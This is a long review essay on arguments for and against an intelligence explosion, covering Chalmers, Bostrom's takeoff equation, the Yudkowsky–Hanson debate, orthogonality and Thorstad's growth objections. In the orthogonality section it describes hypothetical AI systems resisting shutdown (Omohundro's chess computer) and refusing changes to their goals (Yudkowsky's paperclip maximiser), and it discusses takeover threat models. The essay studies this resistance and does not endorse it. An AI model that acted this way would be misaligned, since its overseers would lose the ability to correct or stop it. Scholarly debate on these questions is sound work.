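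McDermott objected that a series of increases will approach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. The last column shows such a case, and Walsh made the same point when he said that a system might improve itself infinitely often and still have bounded intelligence. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that every step is at least as large as some fixed amount. That is correct, but a definition can't guarantee that any machines satisfy it. McDermott's point is better understood as a reason to doubt the second line, which Chalmers agreed one can question.

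The numbers also depend on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers admits that an argument that succeeds on one scale will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he limits his argument to scales that fit our ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent than whom. The induction also doesn't establish how long a generation takes. To get superintelligence within decades, Chalmers further assumes that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

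### Turing and the superteacher

Chalmers offers only brief direct evidence for proportionality. He expects a 10% increase in the relevant abilities to lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designed nothing of importance.

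Thorstad has two main replies. The first is that Chalmers has sampled a single moment, very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still available and nobody had run short of resources. People who doubt the singularity can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. All three columns of the table begin with the same gain of 10%, so we can't tell which column we are in from the first generation alone, however accurately we measure it.

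The other reply is that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer, so the example doesn't show that design ability rises with intelligence. Chalmers could avoid this by talking only about design ability. He would then have to say that Turing's machines were good designers, but Thorstad points out that it isn't obvious they could design anything. It is also doubtful that the gap in design ability between Turing and the average person was small, since Turing's ability was enormous if we judge it by what people design.

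Chalmers reports that a teacher offered him a parody of Good's argument after a talk in Berkeley. If we taught someone to be a superteacher, better than every existing teacher, that person could train even better teachers, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, although the argument has the same form as Good's.

Chalmers suggests that the parody fails because gains in teaching aren't proportional. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains eventually set a limit. He adds that a supporter of the singularity can say that designing AI is different. This seems right, since a designer can give the next machine more memory or a different architecture, whereas a teacher has to work with the pupils' existing brains. But being able to change more things doesn't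 show that the changes will keep producing gains, so the parody still leaves the thesis without much positive support.

Chalmers wrote in 2012 that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on proportionality, because he thought his argument's success might depend largely on it. According to Awret, however, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers responded to a different part of Aleksander's commentary, the claim that designing a mind superior to ours would require complete knowledge of ourselves. He replied that machine learning and artificial evolution could reach intelligence by a route quite unlike ours, and the recent history of AI supports this reply.

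### An explosion without a single "intelligence"

The argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can have more or less of. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general intelligence called *g*. Others think *g* is a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real in humans, it may not exist in machines, and a system that is superhuman at mathematics but has ordinary failures of memory is a reason to doubt that it does.

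Richard Brown, in *The Singularity, Again*, reports a seminar at which the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence may be a "bag of tricks". If it is a collection of separate abilities, such as recognising faces, planning a journey and guessing what a friend will say, there may be nothing in it that could explode. Hutter, who thinks a singularity is likely, also saw a need to work out what an intelligence explosion could mean in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Chalmers agreed with him that it isn't easy to separate gains in intelligence from gains in speed.

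The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans invent will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in it would still matter. Most of *The mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012) instead treated Chalmers's paper as a detective story that reveals its solution only at the end. Chalmers complained that this mistook a paper about the singularity for one about consciousness.

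Chalmers also has a more general answer, which is to drop the notion of intelligence. He replaces it with two abilities, G and H. G amplifies itself, and H is an ability we care about that rises when G does. For any system x, let G(x) be its level of G, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x can create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

- G′(us) > G(us), so we can create a system that has more G than we have.
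- Among the systems that follow, if one has more G than another by some ratio, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio.

If we have 100 units of G and can build a machine with 110, that machine can build one with at least 121, and so on. Both conditions are necessary. If every system could build one with exactly 90% of its own G, the second condition would hold, but our machine would have 90 units, its successor would have 81, and G would keep falling.

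The argument requires only that any level of H, however high, comes with some high enough level of G, so H can rise more slowly than G. For example, if a hundredfold rise in H required a thousandfold rise in G, gains in G of 10% per generation would produce it in 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H rose in proportion to G.

Chalmers's main candidate for G is the ability to program. People can probably write programs that program better than people do, and those programs could write even better ones. This was a natural example in 2010, but it fits current systems less well. An AI system learns to program mostly by training on large amounts of data with many chips, and the code that runs the training is only part of what determines its skill. A machine that programs 10% better might improve that code and still produce a successor that is only slightly better. A wider ability, such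 as skill in AI research as a whole, is a more plausible candidate, although it is harder to measure.

Ord describes a similar trade-off in recent models of self-improvement. Many of them track how efficiently AI systems use computing power, because efficiency is much easier to measure than intelligence. This gives them a definite G, but he points out that they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence.

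### Which abilities would rise with programming

An explosion in programming ability would matter mainly because of the other abilities that increased with it. Chalmers asks about the ability to do science, do philosophy, make weapons, bring about peace and be happy. The ability to break into computer systems would almost certainly increase too, since it depends largely on understanding programs. So would the ability to do formal mathematics, because a proof in Lean is a kind of program that a computer can check.

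Physics is a less certain case. VentureBeat reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. Lean could check the proof, but it can't test whether gravity works as the framework requires. A physicist who programs a thousand times better would finish the calculations sooner but might still wait years for the decisive experiment.

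It is even harder to see why a better programmer should be happier, or better at making peace between two countries. Chalmers replies that H may rise with G indirectly. A brilliant programmer need not be happy, but might be good at creating systems that are. The explosion could then produce very happy machines, if the designers chose to make them. The same reply works for any ability that can be built into a system, but the designers would have to know what they were aiming at, and people don't agree about what counts as being good at philosophy.

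If programming improved itself and little else improved with it, this would be what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Block's doubt about the bag of tricks fits best here, because one trick might still explode, but there would be less reason to expect the others to follow. Chalmers regards the amount of correlation as an open question, and suspects there will be enough to make any explosion an interesting one. The question was still open in 2026, when *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a review of research on self-improving AI, listed transfer across domains as a topic for future work, along with whether improvements can compound over many generations at all.

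### Limits, takeoff and diminishing returns

The obstacles that Chalmers calls structural would prevent any interesting ability from amplifying itself. One such obstacle would be that humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence. He sees little reason to believe this, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the limit. McDermott, despite his doubts, agrees that the lowest level of intelligence needed for civilisation is unlikely to be the highest one possible.

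Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI, tried to prove that there is a barrier to superintelligence. No ordinary computer can compute everything that a machine more powerful than the kind Turing described could. He argued that ordinary computers therefore can't create such a machine, and so can't create superintelligence. Chalmers replied that the conclusion doesn't follow, because intelligence varies enormously within a single class of machine. If human brains do nothing that an ordinary computer couldn't, then a mouse and Einstein are both in the ordinary class, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think Einstein was near the top of it.

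Another structural obstacle is a failure of takeoff, in which more intelligent systems are possible but we can't create them. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a formal argument that no machine could create one more intelligent than itself. It ranks machines by the computable ordinals they know, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. Suppose a machine designs a successor, and knows the successor's code and that everything the successor knows about mathematics is true. The designer can then work out which ordinals the successor knows and name a larger one, so the successor is less intelligent by this measure.

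The assumption that the designer knows all this is doubtful. Engineers who train a neural network have its code, but they don't know that everything it has learned is true. They find out what it can do by testing it. The paper also allows an exception for machines that work together, if each contributes part of the successor's code and keeps that part secret from the others. It therefore gives a reason to expect that machines will not fully understand the successors they build. This is worrying for other reasons, but it would not prevent a takeoff.

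Designers might also get stuck at a local peak, a design that no small change improves even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this is less likely because a mind can vary in so many ways that at least one of them will usually improve it. Unlike evolution, a designer can also jump to a promising design that is quite different from the current one.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a version familiar from current systems, in which progress will be slow if steady gains in ability require exponentially more computing power. The paper adds that recursive self-improvement could in principle more than offset this. The proportionality thesis was meant to answer whether it would, so the thesis still needs evidence from systems that have gone through several rounds of improvement.

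If the thesis fails, Chalmers appeals to speed instead. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if it were no more intelligent than they were, he thinks, it would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the example is extreme. Machines that took a day to do the same work would be about 1,800 times as fast as the project, which would be enough to change the world. But this appeal to speed is no longer the argument from proportional gains, and it depends on the machines not having to wait for factories and experiments.

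### Abilities that nobody uses

Even if machines could design better machines, they or their owners might not do so. Chalmers calls this a manifestation obstacle and thinks it more serious than the structural and correlation obstacles. This category covers all the defeaters, which he divides into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational ones, such as disinclination and active prevention.

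The philosopher Jesse Prinz thought that disaster was more likely than a singularity. At the seminar that Brown describes, Prinz's examples included a pandemic, a scientific experiment that goes wrong and a depressed teenager with a miniature nuclear weapon. In his commentary for the symposium, he added an argument based on Bostrom's idea that we may be living in a computer simulation. If a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings have probably run many simulations already, and we are probably in one. The beings running ours would destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them.

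Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them unattended and look only at the statistics. Nobody would be watching most simulated people, so nobody would have a reason to switch them off. This reply is about as speculative as the argument it answers. Chalmers agreed that Prinz might be right about ordinary disasters, since his own conclusion is only about what happens if there are no defeaters. That condition protects his argument from Prinz's objection, but it also means that someone could accept every premise and still think a singularity is unlikely.

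Chalmers is less worried about shortages. He observes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of a resource such as energy, but he expects the available energy to last for many generations of machines, which may also find new sources.

He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. Machines might not want successors, or people might not want the machines. In a later public debate, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Dennett said that conscious AI was possible in principle but "we're not going to see it", partly because there are already plenty of conscious agents and the ones we made would not be as good. This is a reason not to build artificial friends, but it has little force against building machines that design chips or prove theorems, because those machines don't need to be conscious and companies have strong reasons to want them.

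Active prevention would have to work everywhere, and for a long time. A supporter of the singularity might say that one machine with a strong desire to create better machines is enough to start the process. Chalmers accepts this if that machine is the first above the human level. If it comes later, earlier machines may be able to stop it. He asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether the American government might try to prevent such machines from being built. They agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built them first.

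## Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the speed of takeoff

Chalmers's argument allows decades between the first machine above the human level and superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that this transition, which he called the takeoff, would probably be fast or moderate rather than slow. In his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would leave time to negotiate treaties and train experts, but in a fast one people could do little beyond what they had prepared in advance.

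### Design effort divided by recalcitrance

Bostrom analysed the speed of takeoff with a simple equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. If a laboratory doubles its effort but each unit takes twice as much effort to add, intelligence rises at the same rate as before.

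The LessWrong post *What is optimization power, formally?* objects that Bostrom defines optimization power and recalcitrance only in terms of each other, which makes his equation empty. Bostrom calls the equation only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure intelligence and effort. It becomes a real claim once we measure effort separately, for example by counting researchers, and say how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

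The equation is most useful for showing what happens at the "crossover", the point after which the system itself contributes most of the design effort. The table assumes that people supply a constant effort before the crossover, and that afterwards the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I.

| Recalcitrance as I rises | Growth before crossover | Growth after crossover |
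|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| Stays constant | Linear | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | As the square root of time | Linear |
| Rises as I² | As the cube root of time | As the square root of time |

Growth is faster after the crossover in every row, but only the first two rows could produce an explosion. Even constant recalcitrance doesn't guarantee one. If recalcitrance is k, then dI/dt = I/k and intelligence doubles every 0.69k. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be seconds if the gains came from software. But k could also be so large that each doubling took 20 years, and the takeoff would then be slow.

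### The 18-month example

For his main example, Bostrom supposed that a constant outside effort c had been doubling a system's capability I every 18 months, which he thought roughly matched Moore's law combined with better software. Steady doubling at constant effort means that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, since dI/dt = c/(1/I) = cI. He supposed that recalcitrance kept falling this way up to and beyond the crossover, where the system's own effort equals c. Adding the system's effort, I, to c makes the rate of growth (c + I)I.

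This formula works only if we choose the unit of intelligence so that I equals c at the crossover. It is easier to set I to 1 there, which gives

dI/dt = cI(1 + I), with c = ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 per month

The solution, with t in months after the crossover, is

I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

When I reaches 2, the left side is 2/3, and t is about 7.5 months. The right side reaches 1 at exactly 18 months, when I has no finite value. Both figures agree with Bostrom's. He also wrote that capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, but the exact time is 17.97. At 17.9 months the system would be only about 260 times as capable as at the crossover, and it would reach a thousandfold a little over two days later. The choice of unit also matters, because putting I = 1 into (c + I)I without rescaling would make I become infinite after about one month instead of 18.

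In the same solution, capability (I) was 1/7 three years before the crossover, so it rose sevenfold in those three years, compared with fourfold on the old trend. Bostrom left this out by treating the effort before the crossover as constant. But if a system's contribution grows smoothly with its ability, people should see progress exceed the old trend well before the system contributes most of the effort.

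Bostrom offered the example only as an illustration and expected physical limits to end the growth before it became infinite. The example's main assumption is that improvement keeps getting easier.

### Why improvement might get easier

Bostrom's first reason is that making the first brain emulation might require hundreds of scanning machines, but improving it would be a matter of changing software. Programmers could quickly try changes such as adding neurons to part of the cortex. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but replies that this is true of most new technologies and doesn't show that rapid improvement would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom himself expected recalcitrance to rise again once programmers had made the easiest improvements.

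Bostrom also imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. Within weeks it could master the Library of Congress and know far more than any person. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that this knowledge has helped us only to a limited extent. But no single person has read it all, and one mind might make connections that separate specialists miss. A better objection appears in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book. A machine would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human-level intelligence, so it would already have made this gain. Large language models did develop this way, training on enormous amounts of text before they were good at much else.

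The same objection applies to hardware. Bostrom noted that a system running on one personal computer could be made thousands of times larger for a million dollars, but that a system already running on a supercomputer would be much more expensive to expand. The leading systems of 2026 would be expensive to expand. But the computers needed to train a system can afterwards run many copies of it, as when Anthropic put 1,000 agents to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Bostrom's "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power ready for use when the right software arrives, therefore partly exists. It allows more copies to work at once but does not necessarily make them more capable.

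Bostrom's two remaining reasons are about sudden progress in software. Researchers might be missing just one insight, and a system could jump far past the human level when they found it. Or a system might contain both specialised methods and a general reasoner, and always use whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised methods score 50 and the general reasoner improves from 10 to 20, 30 and 40. The system's overall score stays at 50, but once the reasoner passes 50, the overall score rises as fast as the reasoner's. Thorstad says that Bostrom gives no evidence that either possibility is likely. According to the reading group's notes, the second case shows how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, not why they should expect it to be low.

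### Was the effort constant?

Thorstad's most important objection is to the use of Moore's law in the 18-month example. The research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so hardware didn't improve through constant effort. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware was rising.

This is true of the effort needed for each doubling, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit, and a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than a doubling in 1971. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If effort rose eighteen-fold over the same period, the effort per added transistor still fell by a factor of more than 150,000. It therefore fell roughly as 1/I^0.8, where Bostrom assumed 1/I. If his example used this slower fall and kept everything else the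 same, capability would still become infinite, but after about 23 months instead of 18.

The objection about effort therefore doesn't defeat the example by itself. Thorstad also makes a stronger objection when he argues that intelligence has risen much more slowly than transistor counts. If every doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, intelligence rose at a constant rate while effort increased. In that case recalcitrance was rising, because each added unit of intelligence took more effort, and Bostrom's equation would not give exponential growth, let alone hyperbolic.

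However, this result assumes that a machine's research effort is proportional to its intelligence on that slowly rising scale. A company that doubles its computers can run twice as many copies of a system, and together they may do nearly twice as much research even though no copy is more intelligent. The speed of takeoff depends on how much useful research the additional computing power produces, which transistor counts don't measure.

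Bostrom expected effort to rise because a promising system would attract money and researchers even before it could improve itself. But more money doesn't always bring faster progress. Public funding for renewable energy jumped after the 1979 oil crisis, yet the reading group's notes report surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of progress in the technology.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested thinking

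In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published a year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the same problem as one of investment, asking how much additional thinking a machine gets back if it spends its thinking on improving how it thinks. He distinguished three possibilities. In a "fizzle", each round returns less than the one before, and progress dies out. In a "combustion", the returns are slightly better than break-even, as they have been for the world economy. In an "explosion", the returns are high and come quickly.

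Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction to explain why it matters how soon the returns come. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, the average was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought the average to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

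In AI, gains that have to wait for a new chip factory are like the late neutrons, while gains from better software and rented computers are more like the prompt ones. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving machine to prefer the quick gains even if each was tiny. If the machine keeps reinvesting, an investment that multiplies itself by 1.001 every hour returns more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that multiplies itself by 100 over the same year.

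### The evidence from human evolution

The argument that self-improvement will fizzle is that many problems have an exponentially large number of possible solutions, so each further improvement of the same size takes ten times the effort of the last. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution didn't follow this pattern. It took very roughly two million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and very roughly two million more, not ten times as long, to get to *Homo sapiens*. The human cortex has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and Yudkowsky thinks humans get much more than four times the practical results from it.

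If the pressure of natural selection stayed about the same throughout, what Bostrom calls recalcitrance did not rise over this range. No human ancestor could use its inventions to enlarge its own brain. Farming, science and computers all came from brains of much the same design, so we may learn little from the growth of the human economy about a machine that can redesign itself.

Yudkowsky calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified", and there are several reasons to be cautious about it. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger once language and tools made intelligence more valuable. If so, later improvements may have been harder than they look, because it took stronger selection to produce them. The comparison with chimpanzees also attributes the effects of culture to brains. People with brains much like ours lived without farming for most of the past 300,000 years, so a human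 brain alone doesn't give someone a modern engineer's abilities. The evidence also ends at the human level, and the next improvements could be harder.

The fossil record counts against a general law that intelligence becomes exponentially harder to improve. Under such a law, we would expect evolution, which tries changes blindly, to have slowed down long before it produced humans. But the fossil record can't show where improvement becomes steeply harder if that happens only above the human level.

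### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008 and later in a live debate. He expected progress in AI to come from many small improvements by many firms that buy from each other and copy each other's ideas. He thought no single project was likely to outgrow the rest of the world, because each would depend on the others for most of its tools and knowledge.

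An example in the reading group's notes supports him. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next one arrives barely sooner. Google would get close to the full 10% only if its products did nearly all of its employees' work. Similarly, a machine has to take over most of the work of improving itself before each gain substantially speeds up the next.

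Hanson also predicted rapid change. He mostly imagined a future economy of brain emulations, in which a firm could turn computers into skilled workers by copying emulations onto them. He estimated that this economy might double every week to a month, based on the earlier transitions to animal brains, humans, farming and industry. When he wrote, the world economy took about 15 years to double. He and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about whether one machine would speed ahead or everyone would speed up together.

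They also disagreed about method. Hanson preferred the "outside view", which means forecasting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. Psychologists asked people when they would finish their Christmas shopping, and detailed plans gave worse predictions than the date they had finished the year before. Hanson thought theories of self-improving minds resembled these detailed plans and relied on abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases.

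Yudkowsky answered with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, economists found that a stable relationship between inflation and unemployment broke down when the central bank tried to exploit it, because people changed their expectations. Even a regular trend can fail when its causes change. Moore's law describes progress made by human engineers. If engineers thought a million times faster, they could do as much thinking in about 21 hours as a person could in the time between Socrates' birth and Turing's death, and it would be strange to expect their next chip to still take 18 months.

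Lucas's point seems right, and so does Yudkowsky's complaint that people who take the outside view disagree about which past cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online critic chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. But we can know that an old trend will break without knowing what will replace it. Yudkowsky admitted that his own model gave only vague, qualitative predictions.

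Yudkowsky was more specific about what Hanson's emulation scenario left out. Copying produces more workers, but he expected faster or larger minds to be worth more than additional ones, and better-designed minds to be worth the most, since no number of chimpanzees can replace one human engineer. He also cited chess, where by his figures the program Rybka was about 500 rating points stronger than Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power. (The comparison leaves out Deep Blue's hundreds of special chess chips.) Yet he noted that chess programs had improved especially fast after programmers began to publish their code, which is roughly what Hanson would expect.

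### The debate after AI's progress to 2026

So far, AI development has fit Hanson's picture of many competitors better than Yudkowsky's picture of one project pulling away. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, and neither company has left the rest of the world behind. Progress has also depended on a large outside economy that supplies chips, electricity, and text written by millions of people.

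No one has built Hanson's emulations, however, and trained neural networks reached advanced mathematics first. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth here because he expected better-designed minds to matter more than copies of existing ones. He defined intelligence as the ability to find good solutions efficiently across many fields, and the same general-purpose models now write programs, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

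Yudkowsky was wrong about when AI would learn to predict protein structures. In his typical scenario, a machine rapidly improves itself many times before it gains this ability, which it then uses to build molecular factories. AlphaFold, a specialised DeepMind system, largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020 without improving itself, and no molecular factories followed. Yudkowsky had also suggested that AI might pass from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein in about a month, because the difference looks large only to humans. Language models have instead taken years to rise through this range, and have done so unevenly.

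These failures concern the route to human-level AI more than what happens after the crossover. People still set the goals and supply much of the judgement in AI research, so nobody has yet observed the stage that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought would be explosive. If Hanson is right, several companies would pass through it at about the same time. That would reduce the danger of one company or machine taking control, but they could still move too fast for governments to keep up.

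### Two notions of intelligence

A fast takeoff is dangerous only if the resulting machines have harmful goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument for the danger as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go together with any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
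3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They argue that a generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals and give up bad ones, as people sometimes do. A purely instrumental machine would not do this, but it would not threaten anyone either, because it would be like a Go program with no information about anything beyond the board.

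Their main example is a chess computer that AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined. Told to play as well as possible, it works out that it needs more electricity and computing power, and that it must not let anyone switch it off. Müller and Cannon reply that the computer has to look beyond the game to reach these conclusions. If it can do that, they see no reason it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at chess.

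A system that searches for ways to win seems to have a use for the fact that it can't win if someone switches it off. It could also understand the claim that other things matter more than winning, and even predict who would make that claim, without changing what it aims for. Yudkowsky describes a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It would judge a proposed change to its goals by how many paperclips would result, and would therefore reject the change. Reflecting on its goal gives such a machine a reason to protect that goal.

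Müller and Cannon could point out again that people revise their goals, but people usually do so because of something else they care about, as when a gambler stops for the sake of his children. A machine with a single goal has no other goal that could give it such a reason. The orthogonality thesis is also only the claim that an intelligent system *could* have any goal, so it would still be true if many intelligent systems improved theirs.

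Häggström (2021), a mathematician who has argued that AI threatens humanity, agrees that the reconstruction captures an important part of how many researchers think, but he defends the argument against the charge.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to say that no goal is really better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals. They object that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The other is to say that a machine might know its goal is wrong and not care. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, whereas Immanuel Kant thought that a more rational being would also be more strongly moved to do right. Müller and Cannon doubt that moral knowledge without motivation is possible. If they are right, a superintelligence that learned what was right would have some motive to do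 it, but our safety would depend on a disputed theory of ethics.

The first premise also probably does not need their richer notion of intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's suggestion that we think of intelligence as a production function, which describes how much a system produces at a given task. As with Searle's objection, the designs that a system produces are what matter for an intelligence explosion. The ability to achieve goals in a wide range of situations, including an AI laboratory, therefore seems enough for both premises.

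The argument has a different gap, because the orthogonality thesis shows at most that a superintelligence could have harmful goals, and not how likely the systems people train are to have them. That likelihood depends on how training shapes a system's aims and whether engineers can detect a bad result. Müller and Cannon themselves allow that a highly capable instrumental system could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

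## Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments both require rapid improvement to continue through many generations of machines, and Thorstad thinks neither philosopher gives a good enough reason to expect this. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He gives five reasons: such a claim needs unusually strong evidence, new ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, physical limits end rapid growth, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

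### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before we consider the evidence. Suppose we start by giving the singularity one chance in a thousand. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises this only to about 1%. To raise it to 50%, the evidence would have to be about a thousand times as likely if the claim is true. The few suggestive considerations that he finds in Chalmers and Bostrom would therefore not be enough.

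The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the starting probability. A commenter on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper argued that economic growth has been roughly hyperbolic over the long run, so further acceleration would only continue an old pattern. Thorstad answered a similar argument in the comments on a later summary, Harris's *Summary* (2024). He wrote that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential, and that the economy has moved from slower periods of growth to faster ones without accelerating within them. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this sounded very much like saying that growth has accelerated. Both descriptions fit Hanson's figures, which show steady growth with two abrupt jumps, so a third jump would be rare but not unprecedented.

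There is also a danger of counting the same evidence twice. The main reason to think accelerating growth rarely lasts is that it usually runs into harder problems, slow steps and physical limits. These are three of Thorstad's other objections, so anyone who starts from a low probability because of them can't use them to lower it again.

Another reader asked why the growth has to last, since a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad apparently replied that accelerating growth that soon stops resembles the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. They may be misunderstanding each other, because the number of doublings matters more than the number of years. Population doubled fewer than three times in those two centuries, and ten doublings of machine intelligence in a week would change far more.

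### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. People catch the easy fish in the shallows first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. The eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law fits this pattern.

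The drug figure probably overstates the problem, because regulators also came to demand larger and longer trials. But the pattern appears in enough fields that it would be surprising if AI were an exception. Thorstad agrees that machines have an advantage over human researchers, who have to learn more and more before they can contribute, but he says the main difficulty is that the remaining discoveries are harder to make, whoever does the research.

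However, harder problems don't have to slow progress if the number or ability of researchers rises faster than the difficulty. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took roughly 15% more effort than the last. Suppose machines did this research, and doubling their hardware doubled the amount of research they did. Each doubling would then take less than 60% as long as the one before, even though the problems kept getting harder. If each doubling instead took three times as much effort as the last, it would take one and a half times as long, and progress would slow.

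Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI made the same point about economic models in a comment under Harris's summary. Thorstad replied that diminishing returns are not decisive, since a defender of the singularity can always assume faster growth to make up for them, but he wanted to see a strong argument for that faster growth. This seems a fair request, because the result of my Moore's law example depends on the assumption that twice the hardware does twice the research, and the history of chips contains no evidence for that.

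### Bottlenecks

Even if ideas keep coming, one slow step can hold up all the others. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. The nine-tenths has to be a share of the time, not of the number of steps. Suppose a round of AI research takes 100 days, 90 for thinking and programming and 10 for a training run. Machines that did the thinking and programming instantly would still need 10 days. In general, if a share p of the time goes s times as fast, the whole process goes

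1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. The table gives the result for different values.

| Share of the time that can be sped up | If it goes 10 times as fast | If it goes 1,000 times as fast | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, but his example doesn't support this. In it, research still runs ten times as fast, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. The bottleneck can also shrink. If the machines found a way to test ideas with smaller training runs, the 10 days might fall to two.

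Ord notes that the time needed to improve AI depends on the kind of improvement. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, better training methods take months, and changes to the software around a model can take seconds. He expects the quickest kinds of improvement to run out soon if nothing else changes.

Some commenters on Harris's summary thought the whole objection was mistaken. One argued that the inputs to AI can replace one another. A company that runs short of data can look for methods that need less of it, or use computing power to produce more. Another asked why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman chess and Go programs. But chess programs took forty years to get from their first full game to beating the world champion. Substituting one input for another makes a permanent halt unlikely, but it takes time.

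The AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) had already tried to answer such objections in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, where they went through Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks. They assumed a machine that could understand its own design, and they counted a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level as an explosion, even if it took a century.

On slow experiments, they argued that companies complain about good researchers being scarce and expensive, not about natural processes being too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run short of scientists just as their experiments became as fast as possible. More scientists, or machines doing the same work, should therefore find quicker experiments.

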